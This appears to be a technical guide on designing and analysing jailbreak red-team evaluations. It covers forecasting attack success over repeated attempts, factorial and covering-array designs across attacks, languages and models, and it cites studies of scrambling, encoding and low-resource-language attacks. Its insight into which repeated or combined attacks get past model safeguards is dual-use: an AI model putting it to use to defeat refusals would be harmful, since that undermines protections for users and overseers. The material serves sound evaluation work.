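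How uncertain a forecast from a few attempts is depends on the data. Singh and Singh used public records of Llama-3-8B making 10,000 attempts at each of 128 maths problems. After 1,000 attempts, 6.7% of the problems would remain unsolved. Even perfect knowledge of the results from 16 runs per problem would only place that share between 0.09% and 16.8%. With 64 runs, the range narrows to between 6.6% and 6.8%. On another set of maths problems, a Beta fit based on 64 runs predicted that 0.001% would remain unsolved, when the best estimate was 0.21%. Nearly all of that 0.21% came from one problem, which the model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts. Jailbreak data could have the same structure if one request is far harder than the rest.

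They also give a bound that holds for any distribution, provided attempts are independent. If a share *R* of requests survive *n* attempts, the share that survive *K* attempts lies between *R*^(K/n) and *R*. The first and last rows of the table are these two extremes. With only 100 requests, the 60% is uncertain by about 10 points, so the lower end of the range falls to about 50%.

### Disagreement about the hardest requests

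Biroli's *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the Beta assumption. In his model, the logarithms of the success probabilities follow a bell curve, so very hard requests are rarer than a Beta distribution implies. The exponent then rises slowly as attempts accumulate, instead of staying fixed at α. If the exponent is 0.4 after 100 attempts, success within 1,000 attempts would exceed SABER's 84%. This might explain why SABER's forecasts tend to be too low, though neither paper tests that explanation.

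Biroli fitted his model to at most 100 variations per request and extrapolated to 10,000. The forecasts remained accurate with two judges and on requests left out of the fit. However, the five language models tested had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most experiments added random noise to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an ordinary user can't do.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose another curve, in which the share that survive *k* attempts is roughly

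$$C\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}$$

If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the curve is a power law. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and failures eventually fall exponentially. The 97% row in the table uses μ = 0.002, which corresponds to a minimum chance of about 0.2% per attempt. In the experiments, results for attacks on a strong OpenAI model stayed close to a power law, while those for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B did not.

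Biroli argues that such exponential falls may occur because a test has a limited number of requests. Any finite list has a hardest request, and once the others have succeeded, the average follows that request's exponential curve. A larger list might include harder requests and delay the shift to an exponential fall. Evaluators should therefore not assume that a rapid fall on 100 requests will hold for all the requests they represent.

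Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also use a Beta-binomial fit, but they give extra runs to the hardest requests. Each new run goes to the request with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. Easier requests need less precise estimates because a request with a 25% chance of success per attempt and one with a 75% chance will both almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. On records of jailbreaks, maths and programming, their forecasts were more accurate than those of earlier methods. They could clearly separate the benefit of uneven sampling from that of the better fit only in simulations, where uneven sampling helped most when a few requests were much harder than the others.

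Fitting a straight line to the measured curve on logarithmic axes works poorly because the points all come from the same runs, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much noisier than others. The fitted line can also predict success rates above 100%.

### When attempts are not independent

All these forecasts assume that every attempt at a request has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Many attacks violate this assumption by using the model's replies to choose the next prompt. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attacks, and Biroli's model does not cover them. For these attacks, the only safe approach is to run the whole attack up to the number of attempts the claim covers.

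Attempts that reuse a prompt can also be related. Suppose one in ten rewordings of a request succeeds half the time and the others never work. A single attempt with a random rewording has a 5% chance of succeeding. An attacker who makes 100 attempts, each with a new rewording, has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. With ten rewordings tried ten times each, the chance is 65%, and with one rewording tried 100 times, it is 10%. The evaluator should therefore state whether each attempt used a new prompt or only generated a new response.

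*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers of deployed services limit how often users can send requests and may suspend accounts after repeated abuse. Success within 1,000 attempts could therefore overstate the risk from someone with one account, though not necessarily from someone with many.

Judge errors accumulate over repeated attempts, as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, a request that never succeeds still has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adds that when an attack stops as soon as the judge reports a success, the judge also affects which responses the model generates. A person can guard against both problems by reading the first flagged response for each request and continuing the attempts if it was a false alarm. At two minutes per response, this takes a little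 over three hours for 100 requests, plus time to read any further flagged responses.

### How rankings change with the number of attempts

An attack with a higher ASR on a single attempt can be less effective when an attacker keeps trying. Feng and colleagues compared an attack that randomly scrambles and recapitalises the letters of a request with one that appends text written by a trained model. On GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model had the higher success rate on one attempt, but random changes overtook it by the fifteenth. Within 1,000 attempts, random changes succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained model on 75.2%, according to the same judge. The fitted value of α was 0.37 for random changes and 0.16 for the trained model, so the trained model's successes were concentrated on fewer requests.

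He and colleagues found a similar reversal when they compared 11 attacks with the same limit on calls to the target model. They used 200 requests and stopped each attack at its first success. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack that searches through prompts written by another model had succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five calls, compared with 43.5% for an attack that makes random changes. After 100 calls, the random attack led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The first gap is too large to attribute to chance, but the second is only nine requests and would fall just short of significance in an unpaired test.

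Anyone can count calls to the target, even when the model's size is secret. This count leaves out calls to the model that writes the attacks, which He and colleagues report separately. No attack that used such a model was the most efficient by both counts at every level of success. An evaluator with a compute budget still needs to know the total compute per run, as described in the first section.

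Attacks using random changes averaged 27.4 calls per request on Llama-3.1-8B and 64.2 on GPT-4o, even though each attack stopped at its first success or after 100 calls. At those rates, testing 100 requests would take 2,740 runs on Llama-3.1-8B and 6,420 on GPT-4o, so a few such cells would use up the budget of 24,000 runs.

### Repeating the same attack prompt

Success probabilities also vary between attack prompts. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) generated 384 attack prompts and sent each one 50 times to a simulated application based on GPT-4o. Many prompts almost never worked, while a smaller group succeeded much more often. Freenor and colleagues suggest describing such results with a mixture of Beta distributions, one for each peak, because a single Beta curve can't represent two peaks between 0 and 1.

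Because of this variation, a single success is weak evidence that an attack is reliable. Suppose 90% of prompts work 5% of the time and 10% work 80% of the time. With one attempt per prompt, the ASR is 12.5%, and 36% of the successful prompts come from the group that works 5% of the time. If the evaluator resends only the successful prompts, about 53% will work again. A developer who needs a reproducible example should therefore retest the prompts that worked, and anyone publishing a success rate should state whether one success was enough for a prompt to count.

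### Forecasting across many different requests

A model with millions of users receives many different harmful requests as well as repeated attempts at the same ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the highest success probability in a much larger set of requests than the one tested. They use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as the worst flood in a century from shorter records.

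The method is to estimate each request's success probability *p*, take the ten highest, and fit a straight line between −log(−log *p*) and the logarithm of the number of requests. Suppose the top 1% of 1,000 requests have a probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 1,000. This tenfold increase in rarity lowers −log *p* by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it falls by another quarter for each further factor of ten, the highest success probability among 100,000 requests would be about 2%.

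Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, using Claude models and their untuned versions. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. These results apply only if later requests come from the same source as the test set, so they don't cover attackers who adapt.

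The method also needs to measure very small probabilities. Most of the experiments did this by computing the probability of a particular harmful text directly, which takes one pass through the model but requires access to its token probabilities. Ten repeats on the constructed grid can't measure probabilities this small, because a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding would nearly always fail all ten times.

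### Repeats on the constructed grid

The evaluator could spend 5,000 of the 24,000 runs on completing one cell for each of the five models, trying each of 100 requests ten times. The other 19,000 runs would still allow an average of 40 for each of the remaining 475 cells. The five full cells would measure success within up to ten attempts, but only for the chosen attack and language. Forecasting success within 1,000 attempts would require extrapolating a hundredfold from these measurements, compared with tenfold in SABER's main test.

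If the published results include the number of runs and successes for each request, readers can calculate the success rate within any number of attempts up to the number of runs. Singh and Singh recommend reporting forecasts separately from measurements, along with the range that the data allow. In the earlier example, that would mean reporting a measured 60% within 100 attempts, a range of about 50% to nearly 100% within 1,000, and a forecast of 84% if the probabilities follow a Beta distribution.

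## Fractional factorial designs

The even spread described earlier, with 50 runs in each of the 480 cells, is no longer possible if each cell needs its own preparation, such as tuning an attack to a model or checking a translation. If preparing a cell took as much of the budget as 50 runs, preparing all 480 would use the entire 24,000. In a fractional factorial design, the evaluator leaves out many cells and chooses the rest so that each factor's effect can still be estimated. Lin and Stufken (2025), in *Orthogonal Arrays*, trace these designs to 1945 and note that they are especially common in industrial quality control.

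The saving depends on most interactions, particularly those between three or more factors, being small enough to ignore. If they are not, the evaluator can be confident in an estimate that mixes the effect they meant to measure with the interactions they ignored.

### Building a half fraction

Suppose attack (A), language (L) and model (M) each have two levels, coded −1 and +1, so the full grid has eight cells. To choose four of them, the evaluator lists the four combinations of A and L and sets M = A × L in each. This rule is called the generator.

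| Attack (A) | Language (L) | Model (M = A × L) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play (−1) | English (−1) | Y (+1) | 5% |
| Encoding (+1) | English (−1) | X (−1) | 5% |
| Role-play (−1) | Thai (+1) | X (−1) | 5% |
| Encoding (+1) | Thai (+1) | Y (+1) | 45% |

Every level appears in two cells, and every pair of levels from different factors appears in exactly one. The two encoding cells are therefore split between English and Thai, and so are the two role-play cells, so a main effect of language can't distort the comparison between attacks.

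Each comparison also uses all four cells. Changing one factor at a time from a baseline cell would take four cells too, but each effect would be the difference between only two of them. If every cell were equally noisy, the variance of each estimated effect would be twice as large.

### A model effect that does not exist

The ASRs in the table come from an invented case in which the two models are identical. Both have an ASR of 5% everywhere except under encoding in Thai, where it is 45%.

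In the four cells the evaluator sees, model Y averages (5 + 45)/2 = 25% and model X averages 5%, so Y looks 20 points more vulnerable. On the full grid, each model would average 15%.

The false effect arises because the model code equals the product of the attack and language codes in every cell that the evaluator ran. The comparison between models therefore also measures the attack × language interaction. The two effects are aliased, meaning that the evaluator cannot separate them using these cells. The combined effect of encoding and Thai is 40 points more than the sum of their separate effects. Averaged over the cells, this becomes a 20-point contrast (a difference between two group averages), and the evaluator attributes all of it to the model.

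More runs in the same four cells would only make the false effect look more certain. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) makes this point about a study that ran every chosen combination with two random seeds. The 15 measured contrasts had a correlation of 0.996 between seeds, but each contrast combined the same effects under both seeds, so the agreement doesn't show which effect was responsible.

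Aliasing can also hide a real difference. If model Y were 20 points safer on average, the interaction would cancel that difference and the two models would look the same.

### Resolution III, IV and V

Simple algebra shows which effects a design mixes together. Any code multiplied by itself is 1, so multiplying both sides of M = AL by M gives

$$I = ALM$$

where *I* is a column of ones. This is the defining relation. Multiplying it by any effect gives that effect's alias, so A = LM, L = AM and M = AL.

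With more factors, the evaluator can use a longer product. Suppose the test also includes a filter (F), either off or on, and two temperatures (T). Setting T = ALMF selects 16 of the 32 cells and gives I = ALMFT. The model effect is now aliased with ALFT, a four-factor interaction, which is less likely to be large than a two-factor interaction.

The resolution of a fractional factorial design is the number of letters in the shortest product in its defining relation, written as a Roman numeral.

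| Resolution | Example | Cells | Main effects mixed with | Two-factor interactions mixed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | I = ALM | 4 of 8 | Two-factor interactions | Main effects |
| IV | I = ALMF | 8 of 16 | Three-factor interactions | Each other |
| V | I = ALMFT | 16 of 32 | Four-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions |

Sengupta's study used a resolution V design to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model in 16 of the 32 possible combinations. One change, a gate on the model's attention layers, lowered the prediction error by 0.019 when added alone to the basic model. Someone testing one change at a time would probably have kept it. Averaged over the 16 combinations, however, the gate raised the error by 0.002, which was within the noise. The 0.002 estimate could still include a four-factor interaction among the other changes.

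Smaller fractions need several generators, and the choice of generators determines which effects are mixed together. Lin and Stufken show a 16-cell design for seven factors, A to G, with E = AB, F = BCD and G = AD. The measured effect of A in this design is the sum of A's main effect, the interactions BE and DG, and five higher-order interactions. If the generators are instead E = ABC, F = BCD and G = ACD, every product in the defining relation has four letters. This design also uses 16 cells, but it keeps all the main effects separate from two-factor interactions.

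Other designs spread the error from an interaction across several main effects. Lin and Stufken also give a 12-cell design for up to 11 two-level factors, where each main effect has a correlation of ±⅓ with each interaction between two other factors. In this design, the 20-point interaction from the invented example would shift each of the other nine main effects by about 7 points. These errors are smaller than a single false effect of 20 points, but harder to trace to their cause.

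### Factors with unequal numbers of levels

Most red-team factors have more than two levels. A factor with *k* levels needs *k* − 1 parameters for its main effect, and an interaction needs the product of its factors' parameters. For 12 attacks, 5 models and 8 languages, this gives:

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Overall average | | 1 |
| Main effects | 11 + 4 + 7 | 22 |
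| Two-factor interactions | 44 + 77 + 28 | 149 |
| Three-factor interaction | 11 × 4 × 7 | 308 |
| **Total** | | **480** |

An evaluator must test at least as many cells as there are parameters to estimate. Estimating only the average and the main effects takes at least 23 cells, and adding every two-factor interaction takes at least 172. The other 308 parameters all belong to the three-factor interaction, so an evaluator who assumes that it is negligible could skip up to 64% of the cells.

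The classical way to choose cells for such a grid is to use an orthogonal array. In an array of strength 2, every pair of levels from any two factors appears equally often; in an array of strength 3, so does every triple of levels from any three factors. For two-level designs like those above, the strength is one less than the resolution. Covering arrays, described in the next section, require only that each combination appear at least once (Tzanakis, 2017, *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields*).

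An orthogonal array of strength 2 needs at least 480 cells, as many as the full grid. The number of cells must be a multiple of 60 to balance attacks against models, of 96 to balance attacks against languages, and of 40 to balance models against languages. The smallest number that meets all three conditions is 480.

If the evaluator drops one model, leaving four, 96 cells are enough. The evaluator numbers the attacks 0 to 11, the languages 0 to 7 and the models 0 to 3, then tests each attack–language pair on the model whose number is the remainder when the sum of the attack and language numbers is divided by 4. This tests each attack twice on every model and each language three times on every model. But the attack and language together determine the model, as in the four-cell example, so an attack × language interaction can still look like a difference between models.

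Published designs can have the same weakness. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) ran 32 of the 128 combinations of one eight-level and two four-level factors. Each level of the eight-level factor appears exactly once with each level of a given four-level factor, so the levels of those two factors determine the level of the other four-level factor. The paper describes its main-effect estimates as unbiased, but this is true only if the relevant interactions are negligible.

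### Letting an algorithm choose the cells

When no suitable array exists, software can search for a good set of cells. The evaluator first lists the effects to estimate. The software then builds a table *X* with one row for each chosen cell and one column for each parameter, and looks for the cells that maximise

$$\det(X^\top X)$$

This is called a D-optimal design. If the noise is the same in every cell, a larger determinant means a smaller joint margin of error for all the parameters. If two columns are identical, the determinant is zero.

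The determinant is 256 for the four cells in the first table, with columns for the average, A, L and M. It is 64 for a design that changes one factor at a time from a baseline. Adding a column for A × L to the half fraction reduces the determinant to zero, because that column is identical to the column for M.

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used this approach on systems that look up documents before a language model answers. Their grid had eight factors and 30,720 cells, and they estimated that running every cell would cost over $600,000 in model calls. They planned to run 242 cells to estimate 232 parameters: one for the average, 22 for main effects and 209 for two-factor interactions.

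Their algorithm starts with 242 random cells. In each round, it makes the swap of one chosen cell for one unchosen cell that raises the determinant most, and it stops when no single swap helps. The result can depend on the starting set, so it is sensible to try several and keep the best result. On the constructed grid, choosing 240 of the 480 cells would mean checking 57,600 possible swaps per round, which is a small calculation.

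The plan had 242 cells, only ten more than the model's 232 parameters, and Levy and colleagues did not complete it. They dropped 63 cells that used one document-processing method because, in a separate test, it had slowed the system without improving retrieval. Another 12 cells failed. The remaining 167 were too few to estimate all 232 parameters, or even the 212 that would have been left without the dropped method. Levy and colleagues therefore tested the interactions one pair of factors at a time instead of all together as planned. When pairs are tested separately, an effect of one pair can be mistaken for an effect of another.

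An evaluator should therefore plan for some cells to fail. A 240-cell design for the 172 parameters of the constructed grid has 68 cells to spare, but losing many cells for the same attack or language could still make some effects impossible to estimate.

A D-optimal design can also give biased estimates if its list of effects is incomplete, because the determinant is calculated only from the listed effects. Levy and colleagues checked a selection of three-factor interactions and found none with a correlation above 0.30 with any two-factor interaction. At that correlation, omitting a 20-point interaction could still shift an estimate by roughly 6 points.

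### Cells that cannot be run

Some combinations make no sense. An attack that respells a request in the Latin alphabet doesn't change requests in English, French or Spanish, so the constructed grid would have 15 empty cells, three languages for each of five models. Deleting these cells from an orthogonal array destroys its balance, but the swapping algorithm can search the remaining 465 cells.

The evaluator also has to remove the effects that those cells would have measured. Three attack–language pairs no longer exist, so the model with two-factor interactions has 169 parameters instead of 172. If the evaluator leaves the three extra columns in, the determinant is zero for every choice of cells.

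Missing combinations also change what a main effect means. The respelling attack can't be averaged over all eight languages, so a fair comparison with the other attacks can use only the five languages where all of them work. *LLM GerryMandering* had a similar restriction in its simulated Indian personas, where caste could appear only with religions in which it occurs. The paper fitted all six personal attributes together so that an uneven mix of one attribute would not look like an interaction between two others.

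*TCARD* (2026) develops nearly balanced two-level designs that limit how many treatments are used together, and applies them to prompt engineering. A red-team evaluator who combines several attack techniques in one prompt might need such a limit.

### Percentages and odds

Whether two factors interact can depend on the scale. So far, effects have been differences in percentage points. Statisticians often model yes-or-no outcomes with logistic regression, in which effects add on the log-odds scale:

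$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Adding effects on the log-odds scale means multiplying the odds. Suppose a request succeeds 5% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 19. If encoding the request multiplies the odds by four, the ASR rises to 17%. If translating it into Thai also multiplies the odds by four, doing both multiplies them by 16, and the ASR is 46%. Adding the percentage-point increases would predict 30%. An evaluator would find a 16-point interaction on the percentage scale and none on the log-odds scale.

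Two factors can also have no interaction in percentage points but interact on the odds scale. In the first section's example without an interaction, Thai added 20 percentage points under both role-play (from 10% to 30%) and encoding (from 20% to 40%), but it multiplied the odds by 3.9 under role-play and by only 2.7 under encoding.

Percentage scores are especially hard to analyze near 0% and 100%. When Jadhav and colleagues tested combinations of prompt instructions on programming problems, the reasoning model o3-mini solved 59.8% with no special instructions. Each type of instruction alone raised this by 20 to 30 points, so adding three such effects would predict a score well above 100%. The researchers excluded o3-mini from their analysis of interactions.

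If effects add better on the log-odds scale, an evaluator can fit the model on that scale and convert the results back to percentages for the report. This would not remove the interaction in the four-cell example, because neither encoding nor Thai had any effect alone, and the two therefore interact on every scale.

The log-odds scale has its own weakness, which is that cells with very low ASRs say little about effects on it. With 100 independent runs in a cell, the standard errors are:

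| True ASR | Standard error of the ASR | Standard error of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 |
| 5% | 2.2 points | 0.46 |
| 1% | 1.0 point | 1.0 |

A run in a cell with an attack success rate of 1% carries about one twenty-fifth as much information about the log-odds as a run in a cell with a rate of 50%. If the 1% cell has 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that they all fail, which would make the estimated log-odds minus infinity. Evaluators can avoid infinite estimates by adding half a success and half a failure to each cell, or by using a Bayesian model that treats extreme effects as unlikely.

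This also complicates D-optimal selection. For logistic regression, the algorithm has to weight each cell by *p*(1 − *p*), which the evaluator doesn't know before the test and must guess from the pilot. The weighted algorithm favours cells with ASRs near 50%, which is unhelpful if the test is mainly meant to confirm that certain cells are safe.

### Follow-up runs

The most thorough option for an evaluator who suspects aliasing is to run the other half of the grid, using M = −A × L. In the invented example, model X is now the one tested with encoding in Thai. It averages 25% and Y averages 5%, so the model effect is −20 points. Averaging this with the earlier +20 gives the true effect of zero, and half the difference between them gives the 20-point interaction contrast.

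This doubles the number of cells, and a few well-chosen ones may be enough. At least four explanations fit the original results of 5%, 5%, 5% and 45% perfectly, and they predict different ASRs in two of the cells that the evaluator skipped:

| Explanation | Encoding, Thai, model X | Encoding, English, model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding works in Thai on both models | 45% | 5% |
| Encoding works on Y in both languages | 5% | 45% |
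| Both attacks work on Y in Thai | 5% | 5% |
| Encoding, Thai and Y each add 20 points | 25% | 25% |

With 100 different requests in each new cell, the margins of error would be about 10 points or less, small enough to tell these patterns apart. If both cells were at 5%, the evaluator would also need to run role-play in Thai on model Y, because the weakness might be limited to the one cell that had 45%.

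Larger designs have too many possible explanations to list by hand, so the evaluator can instead add the suspected interactions to the model, keep the cells already run, and use the swapping algorithm to choose only the new cells. Sengupta likewise suggests running either the complementary half or a few targeted combinations to resolve the remaining ambiguity in his study, but he did not run them.

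### Published evaluations mostly use full grids

No published red-team evaluation appears to have used a fractional factorial design. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), which describes an automated system for choosing attacks, notes that existing frameworks often select attacks by hand or test them exhaustively. The studies of language, scaffolding and prompt settings described earlier ran every combination of their main factors. The design of *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a geopolitical simulation presented as an AI stress test, also includes all 3,840 combinations of eight models, three languages, four conditions, two sets of roles and 20 seeds.

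Fractional designs appear in related work. Sengupta used one to compare training choices, and Levy and colleagues used one to compare document-retrieval systems. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) compares several experimental designs on prompts for a DeepSeek model, giving each the same number of responses. It includes prompt length and persona detail as extra factors so that they don't distort the effects of the two prompt features under study. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), a plan for a study of security analysis, has three two-level factors and assigns its human participants to four groups instead of eight.

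Without red-team examples, there is no direct evidence of how often a fraction would have misled a red-team evaluator. The best available substitute is evidence of how large interactions are in full grids and in related experiments.

### Are strong interactions rare?

Designers of experiments usually expect three regularities. Only a few effects are large (sparsity). Main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions (hierarchy). Interactions mostly involve factors that also have main effects (heredity). Li (2006), in a mechanical engineering thesis, measured these regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments.

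Li also found that most of the important two-factor interactions were synergistic. When two factors each raised the outcome, using both usually raised it by more than the sum of their separate effects. If jailbreaks behave the same way, adding the effects of a strong attack and a vulnerable language would underestimate the ASR of the cells that matter most.

Some experiments with language models support the usual assumptions. In Sengupta's study, the largest main effect was eight times the largest two-factor contrast. *LLM GerryMandering* tested 738 pairs of personal attributes on 13 open models and found interactions in an average of 3.0% of them, but that figure counts only the interactions its strict test could detect. In 12 of the 13 models, a follow-up that changed attributes within the same persona found an interaction between caste and class that the main test had too little data to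 detect.

Other results are less encouraging. Levy and colleagues measured three improvements to document retrieval separately, and the gains added up to 47%, but the three together produced only 17%. Across 17 combinations, the shortfall ranged from 7% to 72%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), which analyzed language models' ratings of classroom teaching, contradicts the expectation of hierarchy. Two of the three-way interactions had variances of 0.19 and 0.14, compared with 0.07 for differences between the models' averages. Both interactions involved the classroom segment being rated, which in a red-team test corresponds more closely to the request than to the attack or language.

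The most relevant evidence comes from the 180 cells that Atil and colleagues published. Adding up the variance shares given earlier gives:

| Effects included | Parameters | Variance between cells explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average and main effects | 17 | 67% |
| Two-factor interactions as well | 90 | 91% |
| Three-factor interaction as well | 180 | 100% |

These data are strong evidence against designs that can estimate only main effects. If the constructed grid had the same shares and its cells' ASRs had a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions from main effects alone would typically be wrong by about 11 points per cell. Including two-factor interactions would reduce this to about 6 points if the evaluator knew every effect exactly. A real fraction would do worse because it has to estimate the effects from fewer cells.

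A typical error of 6 points may be acceptable for comparing averages, but it gives little assurance to someone looking for rare failures. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so many cells may have ASRs near zero, with high rates only where a particular attack, language and model coincide. Such a weakness is mostly a three-factor interaction. A design that runs half the cells has about an even chance of including any given cell, and if it misses the weak one, the other results may not reveal it.

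### A fraction for the constructed grid

A fractional design reduces the number of cells to test, but not the number of runs needed for a given precision. If cells need no preparation, the evaluator should spread the 24,000 runs evenly over all 480 cells, because this estimates main effects about as precisely as putting the same runs in half the cells and avoids the aliasing.

If preparing each cell takes the equivalent of 50 runs, preparing 240 cells would use the equivalent of 12,000 runs and leave 50 runs for each cell. For an evaluator who mainly wants to compare models, it is safer to run all five models on the same 48 of the 96 attack–language pairs than to let an algorithm choose the 240 cells freely. The 48 pairs should include each attack in four languages and each language with six attacks. An attack that works unusually well in Thai then affects every model's average, so it can't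 create a false difference between models as it did in the four-cell example.

This plan gives up most of the information about how attacks and languages interact, since estimating that interaction fully requires all 96 pairs. An evaluator who needs that information should instead use a D-optimal design with all 172 parameters and accept a greater risk that the three-factor interaction will distort the comparison between models.

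Either way, the evaluator should keep some of the budget for skipped cells, as after the pilot. Cutting the runs per cell from 50 to 40 frees 2,400 runs, enough to prepare 24 more cells and run each 50 times. Twelve of these cells could be chosen at random to check the fitted model, and the other 12 could be chosen to separate whichever aliased effects turn out to be largest.

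## Covering arrays: trying every pair at least once

A fractional factorial design balances its cells so that the evaluator can estimate the effect of each factor. An evaluator who is only looking for failures doesn't need this balance. If encoding a request in Thai defeats a model's safeguards, a single cell that combines encoding with Thai can reveal it, regardless of how often encoding appears with other languages.

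A *t*-way covering array is a list of cells in which every combination of levels from any *t* factors appears at least once. Sarkar and Colbourn (2018), in *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction*, give a general definition that allows factors to have different numbers of levels, as they do on the constructed grid. With *t* = 2, the array covers every pair, and software testers call the method pairwise testing. On this grid, covering every pair at least once takes 96 cells, while an orthogonal array needs all 480 because it has to include every pair equally often.

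### 96 cells for 196 pairs

The evaluator numbers the attacks 0 to 11, the languages 0 to 7 and the models 0 to 4, then runs every attack–language pair once, using the model

$$\text{model} = (\text{attack} + \text{language}) \bmod 5$$

where "mod 5" means the remainder after dividing by 5. Attack 7 in language 6 therefore runs on model 3, because 13 divided by 5 leaves 3.

The grid has 96 attack–language pairs, 60 attack–model pairs and 40 language–model pairs, or 196 in total. The rule includes every attack–language pair by construction. Each attack runs in eight languages, so its sums are eight consecutive numbers. These include all five remainders, so the attack meets every model. Each language has 12 consecutive sums, so it also meets every model. No smaller array can cover every pair, because each cell contains only one of the 96 attack–language pairs.

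If encoding in Thai fails on all five models, the array will include that failure whichever model the rule assigns to that pair. But if a failure is confined to one three-way cell, and is equally likely to be in any of the 480, the array has only a 96/480 = 20% chance of including it. A pairwise array for the 180-cell grid of Atil and colleagues needs 60 cells, so it would have had a one-in-three chance of including GPT-4o's weakness to the adversarial prompt in Bengali. With three factors, covering every three-way combination requires running the whole grid.

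The array is also poorly suited to estimating effects. It tests each combination of attack and language on only one model, so the aliasing described in the previous section applies here.

Covering arrays reduce the number of tests more when there are more factors. Adding four defence settings and four temperatures to the constructed grid makes 7,680 cells, but 96 are still enough to cover all 412 pairs. One way to choose them is to set the defence to (attack + 3 × language) mod 4 and the temperature to (attack + language) mod 4, adding 1 to the second sum for languages 4 to 7. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of an Android phone with 172,800 possible configurations. Covering every pair takes 29 tests, and covering every triple takes 137.

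### Evidence from software faults

Confidence in this method comes from studies of how many conditions must coincide before ordinary software fails. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The NIST guide adds network security software and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The table gives the percentage of faults triggered by no more than the stated number of conditions.

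| System | 1 condition | 2 conditions | 3 conditions | 4 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| NASA data system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 |

No fault in these studies needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Researchers, including Sarkar and Colbourn, often summarise the evidence by saying that two-way tests find 70% of faults and three-way tests find 90%. Those figures fit the server well but are too high for the collision-avoidance system, where researchers had planted the faults.

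The evidence has gaps even for software. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions. Faults that need a rare combination are also less likely to be noticed, so reports of known faults may undercount them. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but adds that it does not guarantee finding every defect.

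### Why language models may differ

The NIST guide suggests that most faults involve few conditions because most decisions in a program depend on few conditions. Among 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on one variable and 94% on at most two. A language model's refusals depend on learned weights applied to the whole prompt, not on a list of such conditions, so there is no comparable reason to expect only two features of a test to matter at once.

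Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also warn that the method may work less well when a fault depends on a sequence of events. Many attacks take place over a conversation, where each reply affects the next prompt. An array that lists such an attack as a single level doesn't cover the different paths the conversation could take.

The software argument also assumes that a test containing a faulty combination will always reveal the fault. A language model's responses vary from run to run, so including a weak cell in the array does not guarantee finding the weakness.

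### How many runs reveal a random failure

If a cell has an ASR of 10%, a single run misses the weakness 90% of the time. With *n* independent runs, the chance of missing it is 0.9ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success in a cell with ASR *p*, the evaluator needs

$$n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

This gives 5 runs for an ASR of 50%, 29 for 10% and 299 for 1%. The runs should use different requests, since repeats of the same request are not independent.

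Testing each of the 96 cells 29 times takes 2,784 runs, under 12% of the budget. The 95% chance of finding a weak cell applies to each one separately. If ten cells in the array each have an ASR of 10%, the chance of finding all ten is only about 60%, and raising it to 95% takes 51 runs per cell.

A cell can also produce a success without being unusually weak. If every cell had an ASR of 2%, 29 runs per cell would produce at least one success in about 43 of the 96 cells. An evaluator looking for unusually weak cells therefore needs a threshold higher than one success and more runs per cell. With 200 runs per cell, a cell at 2% would average 4 successes and a cell at 10% would average 20.

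For systems with random outcomes, mathematicians have a version of covering arrays in which every combination appears at least λ times. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* (Calbert and Dougherty, 2022) gives upper bounds on the size of the smallest such array, and these can grow much more slowly than λ. For six-way coverage of 2,000 factors with seven levels each, raising λ from 1 to 10 increases the bound from about 6.0 million tests to 9.1 million. The constructed grid has no such advantage, because covering each attack–language pair λ times takes at least 96λ tests.

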